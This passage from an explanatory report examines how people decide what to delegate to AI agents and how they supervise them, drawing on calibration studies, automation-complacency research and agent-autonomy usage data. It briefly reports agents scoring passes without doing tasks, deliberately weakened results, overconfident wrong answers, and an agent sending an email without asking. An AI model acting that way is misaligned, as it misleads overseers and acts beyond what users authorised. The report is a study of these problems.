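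Hedging helps only if it varies with the chance of being right. If an agent adds "I may have missed something" to every patch, the sentence doesn't help the developer choose between patches, and she will soon stop reading it. Models have more often hedged too little. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that language models rarely expressed doubt unprompted. When prompted to state their confidence, the models were wrong, on average, in 47% of the answers they marked as confident. The researchers traced part of the problem to training, where human raters tended to mark down answers that sounded unsure.

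These studies used models that companies have since replaced, and mostly looked at single answers to questions. A delegator who reads an agent's report on an hour of work sees much more text that could impress them, but also has more to check, such as which tests the agent ran.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to admit when it doesn't know. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, including its mistakes, and not to pretend that a deliberately weaker result is the best it can do.

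The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, rank possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When the model should hedge also depends on how much better each answer is than the next. For example, if hedging makes a right answer one point worse and a wrong answer four points better, the model should drop the hedge only when it is more than 80% sure. A user who finds hedges irritating and one who is about to act on the answer would choose different numbers.

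Both companies treat asking questions as a trade-off. OpenAI wants the model to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the trouble of answering another question. Anthropic suggests that on long tasks Claude look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, or make choices that a person can easily undo. It considers stopping most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The checking rule gives the same result, as in the example of the misdirected email.

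These documents state the companies' goals, and a developer can't get a success rate from them. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, agents' confidence was far from well calibrated. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model was much better at admitting that a task is impossible. The company removed the images from a set of questions about charts and recorded how often models answered confidently anyway. Its earlier model o3 did so 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9%. However, a missing image is easy to notice, and OpenAI was testing its own product. METR still has people review suspicious test runs for attempts that got a passing score without doing the task.

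When an agent admits that its work is unfinished, the developer learns of a failure she might otherwise miss. As with patches that pass the tests, she can then be more confident in the patches the agent reports as finished, but she has to check some of them to find out how much more confident to be.

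## How do people decide which tasks to hand over?

Even a developer who estimates the agent's chances well has to compare them with her own. If the agent has a 70% chance of fixing a bug and she has a 60% chance, the agent is the better choice, other things being equal. If she has a 90% chance, she is the better choice. Since the decision depends on the gap between the two, overrating herself by 20 points skews the comparison as much as underrating the agent by 20.

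In the earlier example, fixing the bug herself took 35 minutes, including the expected time lost to her own mistakes, so delegating with a check was worthwhile when $p$ was above about 0.78. Suppose 35 minutes is an underestimate because she forgets how often her fixes go wrong, and the true figure is 50. Then she should delegate whenever $p$ is above about 0.62. If $p$ is 0.70, she keeps the task and loses about 7 minutes. Her expectation of the agent is exactly right, so a record of its successes won't correct her mistake.

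In the experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions, Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to delegate when they thought the AI was more accurate. But several other experiments suggest that people often delegate badly because they misjudge their own abilities.

### Which images are hard?

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, had people sort 100 photographs by choosing one of ten categories for each. A picture of a poodle might come with nine other kinds of dog as alternatives. One group could pass any image to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network whose accuracy they knew. They didn't see its answer, and they earned 5 cents for each correct classification, whether it was theirs or GoogLeNet's.

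| Who classified the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| People, who could pass images to the AI | 74% |
| AI, which could pass images to people | 87% |

The researchers calculated the last result afterwards. They paired the AI with each of 146 people who had classified every image, and used the person's answer whenever the AI's score for its best guess was below 0.717, the average human accuracy. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. But these people had classified both easy and hard images, so the calculation doesn't show how well someone would do if given only images the AI found difficult.

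People who could delegate could have done even better. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on about 94% of images. But being able to delegate raised people's accuracy by only 2 percentage points in this experiment, which could be due to chance, and by about 5 points in a second one.

To find out why, the researchers measured each image's difficulty by how many people working alone classified it correctly. Among the easier images, people sensibly delegated more as difficulty rose. According to the fitted line, they delegated about 2% of the time when everyone could classify an image, and 18% of the time when 70% could. Among the harder images, delegation stopped rising, and people delegated an image that only 20% could classify about as often as one that 70% could.

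Participants' refusal to use the AI wasn't the only problem. In a third experiment, the researchers advised one group to delegate every image they weren't fully certain about. This group delegated 34% of images, compared with 13% in a group without the advice, but accuracy rose only from 75% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the increase means that each extra image they delegated was only about 9 percentage points more likely to be classified correctly.

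The advice was sound, but people's certainty was a poor guide to their accuracy on hard images. On a scale from 1 to 4, their certainty averaged about 2.7 for an image that 20% of people could classify and 2.9 for one that 60% could. A later version of the paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, concludes that algorithm aversion can't explain the poor delegation and attributes it to people's lack of knowledge about their own abilities.

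Feedback didn't help much either. In the second experiment, some participants learned after each of the first 50 images whether they had been right. On the next 50, they delegated 20% of images, compared with 19% for people without feedback, and were barely more accurate. People can learn from 50 results how good they are overall without learning to recognize which images they are likely to get wrong.

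How hard an image is for the average person is an imperfect measure of whether someone should delegate it, because a dog breeder may reasonably keep images that most people should delegate. The measure also doesn't account for whether the AI does poorly on the same images, in which case delegating them gains little.

Letting the AI choose worked well here because its scores separated the images it was likely to get right from those it wasn't. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were much worse at this. If such an agent asked the developer for help whenever it estimated a low chance of success, it would often ask about the wrong bugs.

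### Learning about oneself from the AI

People can get a better idea of their own ability even without feedback on their work. In the first of two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German real-estate agents predicted the asking prices of four apartments. For each apartment, they decided in advance whether their own prediction or an AI's would count towards a bonus. A prediction was correct if it was within 10% of the asking price. Before deciding, some agents saw charts of how the AI's predictions changed with features such as living space and year of construction.

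| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate agents expected for themselves | 54% | 44% |
| Their actual success rate | 11% | 14% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, including delegated apartments | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The charts made the agents less overconfident, mainly by lowering their opinion of themselves. Their opinion of the AI hardly changed (64% without the charts and 69% with them, a difference that could be due to chance). Without this finding, an employer who wanted more delegation might have put all their effort into promoting the AI.

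Agents who had seen the charts also seemed to choose better which apartments to price themselves, since they made smaller errors on those apartments. That improvement disappeared when agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing an apartment's details, so the charts probably hadn't taught them to price apartments better. The size of the improvement is less certain, because average errors of hundreds of thousands of euros may reflect a few wild guesses.

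Better self-knowledge accounted for an estimated 23% of the extra delegation. In a separate analysis, greater trust in the AI accounted for about 31%. Even with the explanations, the agents would have done better to delegate everything, since the AI's average error on its own was about €114,000. Always choosing the better predictor would have reduced that error only to about €92,000. On this task, the agents had much more to gain from recognising that the AI was usually better than from deciding well case by case.

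The second experiment tested whether people could tell their good predictions from their bad ones. Finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans and stated their confidence in each prediction. The explanations again reduced overconfidence, from 11.8 points to 4.2, and raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1%. The share of correct predictions, including delegated ones, rose from 63% to 66%.

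The explanations made people better at telling the loans that were hard for them from the easy ones, but they remained very poor at it. The explanations lowered average confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on hard loans and from 69.8% to 66.2% on easy ones, so the gap grew from about 2 points to 5. The gap in accuracy was 34 points, with people getting about 80% of the easy loans right and 46% of the hard ones, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

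They also made people more underconfident on the easy loans. This trade-off was worthwhile here because most participants started out overconfident, but it might not be for experts who already doubted themselves too much. Confidence dropped mainly among participants who felt that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. This perceived difference could plausibly have lowered their confidence, but the experiment didn't vary how similar the reasoning was.

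### General opinions and single cases

People usually have an opinion of an AI before they consider handing it a particular task. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people in the US to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on that person's age, education, occupation and working hours. Participants first rated their own and an AI's general ability at this. Then, for each of twelve cases, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to judging it, and chose which of them would do so.

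People's general opinions of their own ability and the AI's carried over to their ratings of single cases. Someone with a 10-point higher opinion of their own ability rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on an average case. A 10-point higher opinion of the AI went with a 4.7-point higher rating of the AI. That figure fell to about 1 point among people who had seen how both income and the AI's accuracy varied with the four characteristics, while the figure for people's own ability hardly changed.

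People rated the AI higher on specific cases than in general. Without extra information, they rated it 65% in general and about 75% on the twelve cases. Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism" and describe it as overestimating the AI. In the group that saw only the AI's performance, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gap remained in the group that saw both kinds of information.

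The word "optimism" may be misleading, because the AI was right in 77% of validation cases. If the ratings represent expected success rates, the average of 75% for single cases was more accurate than the 65% for general opinion. Showing people the AI's performance closed the gap by raising their general opinion to 72%, while their ratings of single cases stayed at about 75%. Some of the gap may come from the measurement, since participants gave their general opinions on a seven-point agreement scale but rated single cases on a slider from 0 to 100%.

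People's doubts about their own ability influenced their choices more than their confidence in the AI did. In the group without extra information, when people rated themselves 10 points lower on a case than in general, their odds of delegating it rose by about 36%. Rating the AI 10 points higher raised the odds by only about 12%. With extra information of either kind, people's choices followed their ratings of the AI more closely.

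Whether the result was correct was much less closely related to these ratings. When people rated themselves 10 points higher on a case than in general, the odds of a correct result were about 4% lower, and rating the AI higher had no clear effect. Many changes in delegation make no difference to the result, because it depends on who does the task only when either the person or the AI would be right and the other wrong. People in this experiment were also not very good at spotting those cases. Spitzer and Holstein describe the study as exploratory, and participants got no feedback while they were deciding.

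### Delegating unseen or looking first

In all these experiments, people delegated without seeing the AI's answer. A developer can also ask for the answer and then decide whether to use it, which may be easier, because people often recognise a right answer that they couldn't have produced. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both decisions with the same people. In 24 quiz matches, each team, drawn from 23 experienced players, worked with two AIs from a pool of 16.

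In one part of the match, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer for the team. A wrong answer barred the whole team from that question, and a wrong answer given too early also lost the team points. Teams could "mute" an AI for the rest of the match, so a team that left one unmuted was letting it answer without seeing the answer first. One team muted an AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ.

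Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting the AI, and the teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. But they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted too late 73% of the time, often after the AI had lost them points, and too early 18% of the time. When they were early, it was by about ten questions on average in a twenty-question match, and they gave up a lot of useful answers.

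In the other part, a team agreed on an answer, then saw its two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and could change its mind.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 43% |
| One of its AIs, picked at random | 59% |
| Better of its two AIs, picked with hindsight | 78% |
| Team's final answer | 82% |

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to accept a correct AI answer, and that AI answers misled them 1.5% of the time. The two parts of the match aren't directly comparable, since muting affects every remaining question and accepting an answer affects only one. Still, the teams' success with visible answers suggests that looking at the answer first helps when an expert can quickly recognise whether it's right. A quiz player can judge a name in seconds, but the developer may need half an hour to check a patch.

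Showing a team answers from two AIs adds a risk, because one of them may agree with the team's wrong first answer. When that happened, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 60.7% of the time. The AIs' confidence scores were little help in settling disagreements, since teams that relied on them got the right answer only about 52% of the time.

Teams that were good at quizzes didn't always use AI well. One strong team muted its AIs too readily, and another rejected too many correct suggestions. Practice seems to have helped, because on the hardest questions teams got better over the rounds at choosing the right answer when their AIs disagreed, though they were also learning which AIs to pick as teammates.

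### Tasks people would rather keep

A parent may not want an AI to read their child a bedtime story, even if the AI would read it well. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed people about 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to scheduling a meeting. For each task, about five people imagined doing it themselves, and about five imagined asking someone else to do it. Respondents chose between doing the task without AI, leading with the AI's help, letting the AI lead with a person's help, and full automation. They most often chose to lead with the AI's help, and no task had an average response of full automation.

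Trust was the best predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. For tasks they would do themselves, their desire to delegate had a correlation of 0.52 with their belief in the AI's ability and 0.48 with their belief that it would act in line with their values. People wanted to delegate less when a task needed social skills or creativity. Correlations with motivation were weak, and neither motivation nor risk had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

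Motivation still seems to matter for some tasks. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0. Respondents thought the meeting had more serious consequences but found reading the stories much more enjoyable or meaningful. These averages come from only about five people per task, and the comparison doesn't control for other differences between the tasks.

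The weak result for risk is less surprising than it looks. If a failure does the same harm whoever causes it, higher stakes are a stronger reason to choose whoever is more likely to succeed, and that may be the AI. Higher stakes also make it more valuable to check the work, which is a reason to delegate and have the result checked. This is compatible with a preference for keeping a person involved.

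In the survey, people's confidence in their own ability didn't predict how much they wanted to delegate, but in Spitzer and Holstein's experiment it strongly influenced their choice. The two studies addressed rather different questions. Each survey respondent judged one kind of task, so the correlations compare different people with different tasks, while the experiment compared one person's decisions across similar cases. The survey also predates today's AI agents, and people's views of what AI can do have probably changed a lot since.

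### Actions that can't be undone

An agent can also send, delete or publish things, and people may object to that even when they think it will do the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks and give ratings from 1 to 5 after each one.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
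|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the only task where the students strongly wanted the agent to ask before acting. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the email without asking, and one who had told it to send the email still thought it should have paused. The researchers had considered the assignment the highest-stakes task, but it got about the same ratings as the low-stakes ones. They conclude that high stakes alone don't explain the students' reaction, and suggest that the students reacted to an action that was both irreversible and visible to someone else.

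The design can't separate those two properties. The email was also the least successful task, which could explain some of the lost trust. Although the researchers classed the assignment task as irreversible, the agent only identified a file and didn't submit it, so the student could still correct a mistake. The comparison is therefore mainly between an agent that had acted and one that had given advice.

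Under the checking rule, people would want to approve an email before it goes out, but that doesn't fully explain the reaction. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them, though this was harmless and easy to reverse. They seem to have cared whether they had authorised the action as well as whether it did any damage.

Fourteen of the 20 students worried about privacy before they started, and afterwards several students were uneasy that the agent had read financial documents it didn't need. But the documents were fictitious, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much privacy affects delegation. The students also had to use the agent for every task, so the study shows what conditions they would attach to delegating, but not which tasks they would have kept for themselves.

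People don't always keep the tasks they say they would. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a system in which researchers and an AI agent divide the steps of a plan. In an early study, participants preferred to give the agent searches and brainstorming and keep the higher-level reasoning for themselves. When they used the system in the lab, most gave the agent nearly every step, including the reasoning that the system had assigned to them. Some were curious what the agent would do, and one said there wasn't enough time to work on their own steps.

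## Do people supervise less when they expect success?

After handing over a bug, the developer can approve each of the agent's actions, watch it work, or leave it alone until it finishes. Under the checking rule, a higher expectation of success is a good reason to watch less. Engineers have long worried that people watch even less than the rule justifies, and stop noticing failures because the machine nearly always works.

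### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating a factory or a cockpit can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave operators whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate. The operator's main job is then often to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring a system when little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She adds that operators won't monitor automation effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

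Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether the machine is right. A company installs a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A developer is in much the same position when an agent edits files faster than she can read them.

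Taking over from an automatic system is hard too. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching the system lacks that feel and is out of practice, but has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge recommended alarms, regular practice at manual control, and automation that fails obviously. She opposed making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

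### Two hours in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments on how people monitor imperfect automation. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. In the first experiment, they had to keep a target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervise a computer that monitored four gauges, all at the same time.

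An earlier report on the first experiment, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes how the malfunctions worked. The meters malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. When the computer caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within 4 seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself.

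The researchers gave 24 people computers that differed in reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions the computer caught.

| Reliability | Caught by the computer, per block | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high (87.5%) | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low (56.25%) | 9 | 7 |
| Varying | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Some people worked with a computer whose reliability stayed constant, and others with one whose reliability varied. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they found in the first block, but they did in all 11 later blocks. After the fourth block, the varying-reliability group was finding more than 80% of the misses, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. In the last two blocks, the computer stopped catching any faults. The constant-reliability group then found more of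 the faults than before, but still fewer than the other group did.

The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. On this account, people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. They can't settle on a view of a computer if its reliability keeps changing. There may also be a less psychological reason, which is that people learn more from each look at the meters when they can't be sure how reliable the computer is at the moment.

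Constant high reliability also meant that checking the meters rarely revealed a fault. A person had to find two faults per block, each lasting at most 10 seconds, so someone who glanced at all four meters at a random moment would have seen a fault no more than about 3% of the time. If she missed one, the pointer returned to normal and she got no sign that she had missed it.

But the experiment doesn't show that people watch a machine less when they expect more of it. People whose computer caught 87.5% of malfunctions did no worse at finding the rest than people whose computer caught only 56.25%, which surprised the researchers. If monitoring depended on the expected failure rate, the second group should have been much more alert, since they had more than three times as many faults to find. Each group probably had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.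 Taken at face value, the result suggests that people monitor a machine less when its performance is *unchanging*, even if it is mediocre.

The instructions told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and to supervise the computer as well. People whose computer varied in reliability found many more faults than people whose computer's reliability was constant, without doing significantly worse at the other two tasks. This suggests that the constant-reliability group could have monitored more with little effect on those tasks. They may still have been dividing their attention sensibly, because watching harder takes effort that the scores don't include.

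The effect nevertheless depended on the other tasks. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether reliability was constant or varying. People with nothing else to do lose almost nothing by glancing at the meters, so they have little reason to skip it. This result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and the meters malfunctioned about every 40 seconds.

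A developer who answers messages while waiting for an agent is closer to the version with three tasks. Experience may not protect her from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Approvals and interruptions

Unlike simulator operators, who have to accept the automation that researchers give them, people who use AI agents usually choose how closely to supervise. The largest published record of those choices is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to.

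| What Anthropic measured | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action through automatically | about 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
| Agent actions with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

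A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted. The third row covers the other companies' agents. An "action" there is a single use of a tool, such as running a command.

Experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but stopped the agent more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervised. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse a bad step before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

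The reasons for interrupting give this some support. Anthropic had Claude infer the reason for each of 500,000 interruptions, so these aren't users' own explanations. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

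Only the first of these groups clearly includes people catching mistakes, and it also includes people adding something they had forgotten to mention. If the shares are the same for experienced users, those users gave the agent context or a correction in about 3 of every 100 turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. This could be because they aren't supervising closely enough or because most turns don't need intervention.

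### Watching differently or watching less?

The same figures are also consistent with experienced users supervising less. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 20 of every 100 turns. A new user refuses a bad step in 8 of those turns and interrupts in 5 more, so she stops 13 mistakes. An experienced user approves every step automatically and interrupts in 9 of the 20. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but stops four fewer mistakes.

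Longer turns could also raise the share of turns that users interrupt without anyone paying closer attention. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up study of about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude took about 5 actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users differed by that much, interruptions would fall from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even as they rose from 5% to 9% of turns. This is only an illustration, because someone who has used Claude Code for months can still be a novice at a particular task.

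The two curves also don't show that the same people both auto-approve more and interrupt more. More than half of experienced users' sessions didn't have full auto-approval, and the extra interruptions could have come mostly from those sessions. To tell active monitoring from neglect, researchers would need the interruption rate in auto-approved sessions alone, and preferably the share of the agent's mistakes that users stopped.

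The results also depend on who the experienced users are. The curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Some of these people may have wanted from the start to let an agent run unattended, while people who disliked working that way may have used it less or given up. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched the agent no more closely.

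Human involvement was lower on complex tasks than on simple ones. This is hard to explain by expectations alone, since people presumably expect an agent to succeed more often at editing a line of code than at writing a compiler. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. If approving one action takes six seconds, approving ten takes a minute and approving three hundred takes half an hour. Past some point people stop approving each step, even though more can go wrong.

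Both percentages are probably too high. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, though its labels of no involvement were nearly always right. Anthropic also couldn't see whether someone reviewed the finished work later.

Staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there were fewer failures, rather than because they were less vigilant. If success on those tasks had risen from 30% to 60%, failures would have dropped by 43%, slightly more than the 39% fall in interventions. If it had risen from 10% to 20%, failures would have dropped by only 11%, and people would have been letting more of them pass. This comparison is rough because the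 success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions cover all sessions.

These figures don't measure what users expected. A developer might turn on auto-approval because she thinks the agent will succeed, because she plans to read the patch at the end, or because she is tired of clicking. Asking for approval was also the default, so some of the increase may come from people discovering that they could change it. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check replaces the prompts (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A similar rise in automatic approval today would therefore be even weaker evidence of what users expect.

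Reading the final code does not fully replace approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that some of an agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a password, may never appear in the code it hands over. A developer who switches from approving steps to reviewing patches may be just as careful about bugs but much less careful about these actions.

Some developers supervise less themselves because they hand parts of their monitoring and review to other agents or automatic checks, according to interviews and accounts collected for *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). Rather than rely on written instructions, which an agent can lose sight of, one developer preferred small programs that run at fixed points, because such a program "fires every time". Others looked at changes only after agents had reviewed them several times, because they thought agents and people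 catch different kinds of error. In usage data, these developers would look the same as developers who had stopped paying attention.

### Letting the agent ask

The developer can also watch less if the agent tells her when it needs her. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as complexity rose.

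Claude's classification of 500,000 completed turns gives the commonest reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops are about what the user wants or something only she can provide. An agent that lacks a password has to stop whether or not it can recognize its own limits. Offering a choice of approaches may show that the agent is uncertain, but it may also reflect politeness or a product feature that makes the agent present a plan first.

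Anthropic takes Claude's asking more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The pattern is indirect evidence that Claude can tell hard tasks from easy ones, which is not the same as calibration. A stronger test would compare tasks of similar complexity and see whether the agent asks more often on those it would otherwise get wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they would get wrong, although an agent might ask sensible questions even if it can't quantify its uncertainty.

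For now, the developer shouldn't take the agent's silence as a sign that all is well, because an agent that doesn't realise it has misunderstood a request has no reason to ask about it.

### Do people hold agents back?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, many people supervise models more than the models' abilities require. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar arguments. All three companies sell AI and would benefit if people used it for more tasks, so the evidence deserves a close look.

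Anthropic's evidence is that interventions fell while success rose, and that Claude Code worked for longer before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause and that existing models could already have worked for longer.

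That inference is reasonable but uncertain. People need time to learn what a new model can do. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their expectations about half as far as they should have after each result. If users learn about each new model this slowly, autonomy could rise smoothly even if better models caused the whole increase. The overhang would then be a delay after each release rather than a lasting reluctance to delegate.

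The longest turns are also a small and unusual sample. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast. A short turn doesn't show that a user is limiting the agent, since she may have asked for something small.

Anthropic compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent runs. In 42 minutes, an agent working ten times as fast as a person would do seven hours of human work, which exceeds METR's figure, while one working twice as fast would do only 84 minutes' worth. The figures would match at about seven times human speed, so without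 knowing the agent's speed, we can't tell whether the longest turns fall short of what the model can do.

A faster model would widen the apparent gap, because it would finish the same task in a shorter turn. Splitting work between several agents at once would also widen it. A turn in Claude Code also ends whenever the agent asks a question, whereas METR's agents work without human help.

A 50% horizon also isn't enough to decide how much autonomy to grant. If its success curve is as steep as the one used earlier for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a five-hour horizon reaches the developer's 91% threshold only on tasks that take a person about 20 minutes or less. She could let it run for hours and still be right to read nearly everything it produces.

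The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. On that view, when people let an agent do less alone than it could, the limit may be deliberate. For example, a hospital might reasonably require a doctor to approve prescriptions even from an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

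The figures also exclude some unattended work. Anthropic's run times come from interactive sessions, in which a person is typing to the agent. Non-interactive use is a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, according to Anthropic's follow-up study, which also left it out. Excluding this use probably makes people look more reluctant to let agents run alone than they are.

Run times have kept growing. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis that covers newer models, finds that the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour and that over 80% of long-running turns involve little supervision. It also reports that long-running agents produce more code, but this doesn't show whether it was right to supervise them so little.

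A company could test for an overhang by randomly letting some users' agents run longer before stopping for approval, then comparing how much correct work the agents finish, how much damage they do and how long people spend repairing it. If the extra autonomy produced more good work even after subtracting the damage and repair time, people had been giving the agents too little autonomy. Long runs and rare interruptions show how much autonomy people grant, but judging whether that amount is right requires such a comparison.

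## When people do check, do they catch the failures?

To use the checking rule, we need a realistic value for $d$, the chance that a check finds a failure if there is one. Two studies from 2026 measured something close to it. Programmers reviewing an agent's code fixed about 39% of the hidden faults, and people approving an agent's commands refused about 14% of the dangerous ones.

### Code that passes its tests

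Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, such as working out what gym members owe. A coding agent wrote its solution straight into the file, and the programmer had to get the code to pass automatic checks before submitting it. The researchers warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. For each programmer, the agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the checks on two, and passed them despite a planted fault on the other two.

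Programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result. Their success depended heavily on the fault.

| Task | Silent fault | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
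| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

If the developer's $d$ is 0.39 instead of 0.6 and her other figures stay the same, reading a patch that has passed the tests is worthwhile only when $p$ is below about 0.86, down from 0.91. The threshold would be 0.93 for faults as easy to find as the refund fault, and 0.31 for faults as hard to find as the class-time fault. She can't know beforehand which kind of fault a patch contains, so even a well-measured average may be a poor guide to a particular check.

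Better programmers caught more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

### Where the checks went wrong

Hardly anyone simply trusted the tests. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something more, such as running the code again or questioning the agent. The researchers traced what each programmer did, which shows where the 43 unsuccessful attempts broke down:

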